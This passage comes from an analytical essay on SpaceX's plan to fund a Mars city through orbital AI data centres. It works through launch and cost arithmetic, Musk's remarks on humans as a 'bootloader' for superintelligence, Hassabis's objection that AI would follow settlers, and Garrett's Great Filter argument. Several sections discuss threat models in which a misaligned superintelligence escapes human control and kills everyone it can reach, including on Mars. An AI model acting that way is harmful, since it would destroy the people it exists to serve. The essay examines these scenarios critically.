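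The column repeats an estimate that Starship would need 70 to 135 launches per gigawatt, which works out to about 30 to 57 satellites per flight. At that rate, launching 100,000 satellites would take between 1,750 and 3,400 flights. At 145 flights a year, SpaceX would need at least 12 years and would miss the 2035 deadline even if it started in 2027. At 456 flights a year, it could meet the deadline, but between about 45 and 90 percent of the flights would have to carry Starmind.

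Replacing worn-out satellites would be harder still. Mediasat reports that the new Starlink satellites should last about five years. If Starmind's satellites lasted as long, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 replacements a year, which would require at least 3,500 launches.

Technicians also can't visit a satellite when a chip fails, and radiation makes failures more likely. The *PJ Media* columnist isn't worried about old chips, because a satellite has no electricity bill and may be worth running for up to ten years. His source for this is Grok, the chatbot that SpaceX now owns.

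Launching would be a small part of the cost of orbital computing if launch prices fell to $100 per kilogram, which is far below any present price. Putting a gigawatt of computing in orbit would then cost about $1.3 billion, while the chips alone would cost $30 to $50 billion. Orbital computing could also avoid the five to seven years that a data centre on the ground may have to wait for power lines. But Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that orbital computing would cost between one and a half and more than three times as much as the same capacity on Earth. He expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the licence, but SpaceX itself warns investors that its orbital AI and interplanetary plans "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon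 Cities*.

If orbital computing loses money, it can't pay for a city on Mars. Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of settling Mars, fears that a failure could bring down Musk's whole business empire.

### What Musk wants people for

Musk argues for settling other planets to ensure human survival. He says a war, an asteroid or some other disaster could end civilisation on Earth, and a self-sufficient city elsewhere would keep it going. At Davos in January 2026, he compared humanity to a "tiny candle in a vast darkness" that could easily go out, according to Condon and O'Brien (2026).

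Musk has also described a smaller role for people, as the "bootloader", or startup program, for digital superintelligence. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans weren't merely that, but that it looked more and more probable. In April 2025 he repeated that it looked that way and left out the hope. In the October 2026 post that Torres discusses, he described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for the bootloader. He seems to have gone from fearing this outcome to accepting it, and perhaps to welcoming it.

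It's possible to hold both views. Even if humans are a bootloader for AI, AI doesn't have to eliminate them, and someone could want humans to survive on two planets while machines settle everything else. That would be a partition with a slightly larger human share. But if what matters is consciousness of any kind, and machines can have it, a backup of humanity is no longer essential, because a fleet of conscious machines would preserve consciousness at lower cost.

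Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel in February 2026 that humans could hardly control AI once they had only a small part of the total intelligence, and that the best they could do was give it good values. He wants xAI's systems to care about understanding the universe because he hopes they would then find humanity interesting enough to preserve. Moravec also relied on machines' curiosity, but a curious AI might learn more from experimenting on people than from leaving them alone.

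For now, Musk makes these decisions himself. According to the prospectus, he held 85.1 percent of the votes at SpaceX and was expected to keep more than half after the share sale. OpenAI says he wanted similar control there in 2017, when he was one of its backers. In its account, quoted by R&D World, he hoped to raise $80 billion for a city on Mars, asked for full control, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling human-level AI. OpenAI published this during a legal fight with him, so it isn't a neutral source. Even without its account, it's clear that the human half of the plan depends heavily on Musk's wishes, since a later owner could keep the profitable satellites and cancel the city.

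### Hassabis's reply to the backup argument

The best-known objection to Musk's plan is that AI would simply follow people to Mars. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised it when he met Musk at SpaceX's factory in 2012. Maureen Dowd writes in a 2017 *Vanity Fair* profile of Musk that each man claimed to be working on the most important project in the world, and that Hassabis, amused, made the objection after Musk said people needed Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on them.

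The New York Times gave a different account in 2023, in which Musk described Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't come too, and Musk, who hadn't thought of that, was speechless. He later invested in DeepMind. The two accounts differ on who first brought up AI, but Hassabis makes the same point in both.

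A second planet works as a backup by separating risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an asteroid, a war or a disease killing everyone on one planet is 1 percent a century. If two self-sufficient planets face that risk independently, the chance that both die out in the same century is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone it can reach, the total risk with one planet is 10.9 percent. With two planets it is still 10.0 percent if the AI can reach Mars, because the second planet removes nearly all the risk from asteroids, war and disease but doesn't reduce the risk from AI.

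A settlement on Mars could still protect people from weaker AI. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a plague, for example, the six-month voyage would act as a quarantine. An AI that depended on power stations and factories on Earth might also kill the people there and then be unable to launch anything. But a superintelligence that wanted the solar system's material would have no reason to stop at Earth, and its signals would take at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars.

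SpaceX's plan strengthens Hassabis's objection, because AI would travel with the settlers or arrive before them. The company intends to build Grok into its rockets and spacecraft, Musk has talked of sending robots to Mars before people, and settlers would depend on machines for air. A colony meant as a refuge from AI would have to do without most of this technology, at least until someone showed it was safe. Without it, the colony would grow more slowly and need supplies from Earth for longer.

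The Moon is an even weaker refuge. Musk says a city there is the faster way to secure civilisation's future, but Zubrin argues that the Moon lacks the resources to make a city self-sustaining. If he is right, the city's residents would die soon after supply ships stopped coming.

### Garrett's argument about timing

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024) that a species typically develops superintelligence before it has a stable home on a second planet as a backup, and then perishes. If he is right, a technological civilisation would usually last less than 200 years.

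Garrett uses this to explain why astronomers have found no signals from aliens. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy as the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If one appeared every year, which is optimistic, and each lasted 200 years, the Milky Way would contain 200 at any moment. They would typically be thousands of light-years apart, so most would be gone before their signals reached a neighbour.

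The 200-year figure rests on several assumptions. It counts from when a species can send and receive signals between the stars, which humans could do by about 1960. In an article for *The Conversation*, Garrett puts superintelligence on Earth at around 2040, which would make the interval only 80 years. He assumes that settling another planet takes longer than developing superintelligence, because bodies are hard to keep alive in space while software improves quickly. He also has to assume that nearly every civilisation follows the same course, since even one exception could spread across the galaxy.

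The weakest assumption is that when superintelligence ends a species, the species' signals end too. Machines that replaced their makers could launch probes and build collectors around stars, which would be easier to notice than radio messages. Garrett answers that AIs controlled by rival states might destroy each other along with everyone else. That could happen, but to explain the silence it would have to happen almost every time. The silence also fits many other explanations, including that life hardly ever begins, so although it is consistent with a lifetime of 200 years, it isn't evidence for that number.

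The comparison between the two schedules doesn't depend on aliens, however, and Musk's own dates support it. At Davos he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031. He hopes to start building a city on Mars around the same time and expects the work to take more than 20 years. By his forecasts, everyone except a few astronauts would still be on Earth when superintelligence arrives.

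Garrett wants rapid regulation of AI and faster settlement of space. He argues that separate settlements would give humanity several chances, and that people could test dangerous systems in one remote place without risking everyone. Hassabis's reply applies here too, because a test site protects the other settlements only if the AI can't leave it. Speeding up settlement is also harder than delaying AI as a way to change which comes first. Even Plan A's delay until 2040 would end before Musk expects a self-sufficient Mars. Waiting until 2100, as Alexander would if the AIs asked for it, would extend the delay about half a century past Musk's date.
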